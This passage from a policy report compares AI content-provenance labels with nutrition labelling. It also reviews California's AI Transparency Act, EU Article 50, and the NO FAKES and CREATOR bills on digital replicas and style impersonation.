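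The ingredient also has to be easy to replace. In Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), Dariush Mozaffarian, the meta-analysis's senior author, pointed out that trans fat and sodium are additives, which companies may find easier to change than the fat or calories naturally present in food. The meta-analysis found no significant change in the sugar, saturated fat or total calories of products, although few studies examined these.

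### Do AI labels change what producers make?

The closest equivalent to removing trans fat would be for creators to stop making deceptive pictures, or to use less AI where their audience dislikes it. There seems to be no study that measures either. Research on audiences only weakly indicates what creators might do. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies in which posts with AI labels got less engagement. This might discourage creators from using AI, but it might equally discourage them from admitting it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite another experiment in which labels made no difference to engagement.

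Creators who dislike an AI label are more likely to hide it than to change how they work, because hiding it is so easy. They can often take a screenshot and post the same picture without its Content Credentials, whereas a cereal company that dislikes its sugar figure has to change the cereal or break the law. The Washington Post found that services for removing Sora's visible watermark appeared online within the same month that OpenAI released the app.

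Food companies make similar choices when a scheme is voluntary. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* notes that they can label only their healthier products or those that are easy to reformulate, and suggests that mandatory schemes probably have more effect on recipes. Shangguan and colleagues found no clear difference between voluntary and mandatory labelling, but they had very few studies of producers to compare. Content Credentials are also mostly voluntary, so creators can likewise choose which of their work to label.

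The companies that build AI generators have changed their behaviour somewhat. Google applied C2PA metadata more consistently in Indicator's second audit than in its first, and OpenAI added watermarks to its images and later to its audio. These changes make the output easier to label without making it less deceptive.

The two bodies of evidence are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Food researchers have measured what people bought and ate and what the products contained, although many of their studies were not randomised and few followed people long enough to measure their health. In the media experiments, researchers mostly asked people what they believed about posts in a mock feed. Someone can tell a researcher that a picture looks fake and still share it. To match the food studies more closely, researchers would count how many deceptive posts creators make, and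 how often people share them, before and after a platform introduces labels.

Meta's December 2026 rule would suit such a study because it gives creators a reason to disclose. If Meta detects realistic AI content without a label, it will limit the post's reach until the creator adds one or successfully requests a review, and it will stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, describes this as putting more of the onus on creators. Creators who expect to be caught now have more to lose by hiding their use of AI than by disclosing it, but whether they expect to be caught depends on how well Meta detects unlabelled content. In September, Instagram still missed both files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with Kling, a widely used AI generator.

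## Which of Adobe's requests have become law?

Congress does not appear to have enacted either the provenance requirements or the anti-impersonation right that Rao asked for. California has adopted much of what he wanted on provenance, and the European Union has adopted part of it. Meta's December rule is a company policy that Meta can change at any time, not a legal duty of the kind Rao wanted Congress to create.

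### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has since amended it three times. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the original bill, made a comparison close to Adobe's, calling the record a "nutrition list" of what went into making the content, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

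The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the duties on AI companies by seven months, and they took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must include the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Companies must also offer a free tool for reading the disclosure.

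Governor Gavin Newsom signed further changes on 30 September. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, extends these duties to generators with fewer than a million monthly users. It also requires the disclosure to state whether AI created the content or only altered it, which partly answers Rao's point about mixed images. Minor changes such as cropping or adjusting the colour don't count. Removing an object isn't listed among them, so Parsons's photograph of a candidate with a distraction removed would probably need a disclosure.

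The same bill ended the requirement to offer users a visible label. Becker's explanation was that a visible label can imply that anything without one is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Höltervennhoff and colleagues found some evidence of this in their experiment. But viewers see a hidden disclosure only if a platform displays it or they check the file themselves.

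### The duty to keep the record

Rao's preservation duty is in the part of the act that applies to large platforms from 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the current wording, which was also signed on 30 September. That part covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They must detect provenance data, show whether it identifies the content as AI-made or camera-made, and let users inspect the details. They must also not "knowingly strip" system provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload or download, as far as technically feasible.

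This is close to the "preserve and display" rule that Rao described to Tillis. It would forbid much of the stripping that the Washington Post found. But Rao wanted the rule to cover every product or platform that receives provenance metadata, and California's version leaves out small platforms and ordinary editing software.

The act also does little for artists who want credit. It defines system provenance data as information that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, and it does not require platforms to keep personal information. A platform could therefore keep the statement that someone used Photoshop and drop the artist's name. A "Do Not Train" tag probably falls outside the definition too, because it concerns permission rather than the content's origin or authenticity.

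The act also does not expressly require a platform that compresses a picture to sign a new manifest recording the change. If the platform leaves only the old manifest attached, viewers would get an invalid record, which can make them distrust an authentic picture.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers can sue. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform would owe about $1.8 million for a full year, which is trivial for Meta or Google. The penalty would be far larger if the court counted every affected post separately.

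The rules for camera and phone makers take effect last, in 2028. Their new devices must give users the option of recording the manufacturer, model, date and time, with recording on by default. A separate rule forbids websites, from January 2027, from knowingly offering downloads of AI models that do not add the required disclosures.

### Europe requires marking at the source

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The people and organisations that use these generators, whom the act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

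These rules applied from 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave some providers more time. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. That deadline has passed. Content in circulation before August does not need marking, according to Cobalt (2026), although the Commission recommends it where feasible.

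The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes ways to comply with Article 50 and offers an optional EU icon for visible labels. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey Article 50. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories and named Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies committed to the code.

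Article 50 does not create the duty to preserve records that Rao requested. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, so Meta has to mark what its own generator makes, but a platform that only hosts someone else's picture is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that made it. The EU's separate Digital Services Act mentions marking deepfakes as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, which is weaker than a general ban on removing records.

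| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Start | Stops platforms removing records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AI companies | Makers of image, video and audio generators | Add a hidden disclosure | 2 August 2026 | No |
| California, platforms | Large online platforms | Detect, show and keep records | 1 January 2027 | Yes, with exceptions |
| California, devices | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Add records by default on new devices | 1 January 2028 | No |
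| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI generators | Add a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | No |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers of AI systems | Disclose deepfakes and some text | 2 August 2026 | No |

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The COPIED Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would restrict the removal of provenance information and the use of marked work for AI training without consent. It would therefore partly meet Rao's requests on platforms and "Do Not Train" tags. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require a record of how an image was made.

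*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, describes California as acting "in the absence of federal leadership". The statute's start date is August 2, a day later than the title states. Washington state has passed a similar law.

### Could compulsory records expose people?

The main objection to compulsory records is that they could endanger people who make media. A protester who films a police beating may want viewers to trust the video without the police learning who filmed it. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, has argued that provenance should show how someone made media without requiring the maker's identity. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, has raised related concerns about what C2PA records could reveal.

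Supporters of C2PA reply that the standard makes identity optional. This is true, and California's law doesn't require anyone's name either. The law bars AI companies' checking tools from showing personal information unless the person concerned has agreed. The notice asking for that agreement must warn that information embedded in an exported file can't be removed from copies already in circulation.

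But a record can help identify someone without naming her. If the protester's phone records its model and the exact time, the police could compare that with footage of who was standing nearby. If someone uses an AI generator to disguise a witness's face, the file would contain a unique identifier. The AI company might be able to match it to that person's account if it keeps the right logs, and a court might order it to do so.

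California lets people choose whether to include a record from a new camera, but the default setting also matters because someone filming in an emergency is unlikely to open the settings first. If she does turn the record off to protect herself, viewers may doubt the video.

The platform rule's exception for personal information applies to the duties to detect and display records, but not to the ban on stripping them. The ban covers digital signatures, which the act defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. C2PA signatures usually identify a product, so most people would not be exposed. But if a journalist signed a file in her own name and later needed to hide her identity, a platform might have to keep the signature.

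Becker's office also predicted that, under the law, consumers would learn where content came from "and, in many cases, who created it", and that cameras would record where someone took a picture. The statute requires neither the creator's name nor the location. A government or an employer can still require a field that a technical standard makes optional, so whether it stays optional depends on the law that applies the standard.

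### A right to sue over imitation

In September 2023, two months after the hearing, Adobe named its proposed anti-impersonation right the FAIR Act, short for Federal Anti-Impersonation Right. The proposal kept the tests of intent and commercial gain that Rao had described, along with statutory damages. Someone who arrived at a similar style by accident would not be liable, and an artist would sue the person who misused an AI tool rather than the company that made it.

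That last condition means that if a customer uses Firefly to copy an illustrator, the illustrator sues the customer rather than Adobe. This is defensible because Adobe cannot know what every customer intends, but it leaves artists to pursue people who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

At the hearing, Sag objected to statutory damages. These fixed awards help artists who cannot prove a loss, but they can also encourage people to bring weak claims in hope of a settlement. Brooks wanted to separate likeness from style, since a face or voice belongs to one person but many artists may share a way of drawing. Harleston questioned whether the commercial test was too narrow, since a cloned song can harm a singer even if the person who posts it earns nothing.

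The US Copyright Office addressed the same questions in a July 2024 report on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a person's voice or appearance. It recommended a federal law to protect everyone from them, even when the use is non-commercial, because the harm is often personal. This supports Harleston's objection. Unlike Sag, the Office also saw a role for statutory damages. It sided with Brooks on artistic style, advising against including it in the law for now. Copyright law is meant to leave style free for other artists to build on, and artists can already sue over copied works and some kinds of misleading sales.

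### Two bills on likeness

Representative Darrell Issa introduced the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act in September 2024. It would have amended trademark law to help people sue over digital replicas that could confuse the public, but it would not have protected artistic style. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The NO FAKES Act has gone further. Senator Coons, who chaired the 2023 hearing, introduced the latest version on 20 May 2026 with 15 co-sponsors, including Klobuchar, Tillis and Blumenthal. The sponsors are eight Democrats and eight Republicans. The Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 24 June.

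The original May text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual control over the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas. It has no general requirement that the person making or sharing the replica seek a profit. Platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid notice, and some would also have to remove later uploads that match it. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes a new procedure that would let whoever posted the material contest its removal.

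This would help the candidate in Klobuchar's example more than Adobe's proposal would, because someone faking a politician's speech may want votes rather than money. It would not help an illustrator whose style someone has copied without using her face or voice.

### The CREATOR Act

Adobe now supports a separate bill to protect artists, the CREATOR Act. Representative Beth Van Duyne introduced it on 2 June 2026, and the House referred it to its Judiciary Committee. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* gives the example of Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia. To show off its technology, an AI platform generated images imitating her work without permission, then approached her with them.

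The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026) is a bill that would let visual artists sue over "stylistic impersonation". It would apply when someone deliberately uses AI to imitate a particular artist's distinctive characteristics and the result is likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work. The bill covers only still images, so an animator whose style someone copied in a film would have no claim.

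Under the bill's text, artists could sue platforms as well as individuals, as Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* reported. Adobe, by contrast, describes the target as the "bad actor" who uses AI to fake an artist's identity. The bill protects platforms that follow its takedown rules. An online service would be liable for a user's picture if it received a valid notice or court order and then knowingly failed to act quickly to remove it. It would not have to search for impersonations, but a service that sold them itself would not have this protection.

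Toolmakers could also be liable, which goes further than Adobe's 2023 proposal, but only if they intentionally configured a product to imitate artists and advertised it for that purpose. The maker of a general-purpose generator such as Firefly would not be liable for what its users chose to do. Lara's case is less clear because, although the AI company made the images itself, showing them privately to her might not count as distributing them publicly or exploiting them commercially.

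The bill is also less limited to commercial use than Adobe suggests. It covers public distribution, which it defines as making a work available "whether for sale or otherwise". Adobe says the bill does not restrict fan work, but the listed exclusions, which include parody, criticism and news reporting, do not mention it. A fan who used AI to copy an illustrator and posted the result for free would probably have to argue that it was neither misleading nor likely to affect the illustrator's market.

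A commercial actor who intentionally impersonated an artist would owe statutory damages of $10,000 to $100,000 per work, or up to $150,000 for wilful violations. Someone who sold 20 such pictures could owe at least $200,000. Anyone who knowingly sent a platform a materially false complaint would owe at least $5,000. That might discourage false takedown notices, but it does not directly address Sag's concern about weak lawsuits.

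Deciding what belongs to an artist's style is a harder problem. Smith (2026), in *Copping My Style*, compares the bill with the "Blurred Lines" case, in which Marvin Gaye's family won a lawsuit over a song that critics of the verdict thought had copied only a general feel. He fears that companies and estates will use the right against younger artists. The Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann makes a similar point about the ambiguity of "style" in an article that Currier, who runs an ethics blog, reposted. The bill excludes genres, common styles and general influence, and it applies only to work that AI produced at least in material part. Those limits would protect someone who paints by hand, but courts would still have to separate an artist's own characteristics from those of her genre.

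Smith also suspects that Adobe wants to license artists' styles to its customers, though Adobe has not said so. The bill would allow artists to license or transfer the right, so a publisher with enough bargaining power could demand the rights to an illustrator's style as a condition of hiring her. The NO FAKES text would prevent people from permanently signing away control of their likeness while they are alive.

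### Why a label cannot replace the right to sue

Suppose a shop sells AI-made greeting cards that imitate Lara's drawings and attaches an accurate Content Credential to every picture online. Customers could learn from the credential that AI made the cards, but some would still buy them, and Lara would lose those sales. Under the CREATOR Act, the credential might help the shop argue that it misled nobody, but it would not defeat a claim that the cards affected the market for her work.

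A right to sue cannot replace the label either. If Lara won, she could receive money and a court could stop the sales, but people who had already seen the pictures might not learn how the shop made them. And nobody could sue under these bills over a fake video of an explosion with no recognisable person in it, even though viewers would need to know where the video came from.

The record might still help Lara in court. If it included a prompt that named her, she could use it to show that the imitation was deliberate. But neither C2PA nor California's hidden disclosure requires software to record prompts. A shop that expected a lawsuit could also remove the credential before posting the picture.
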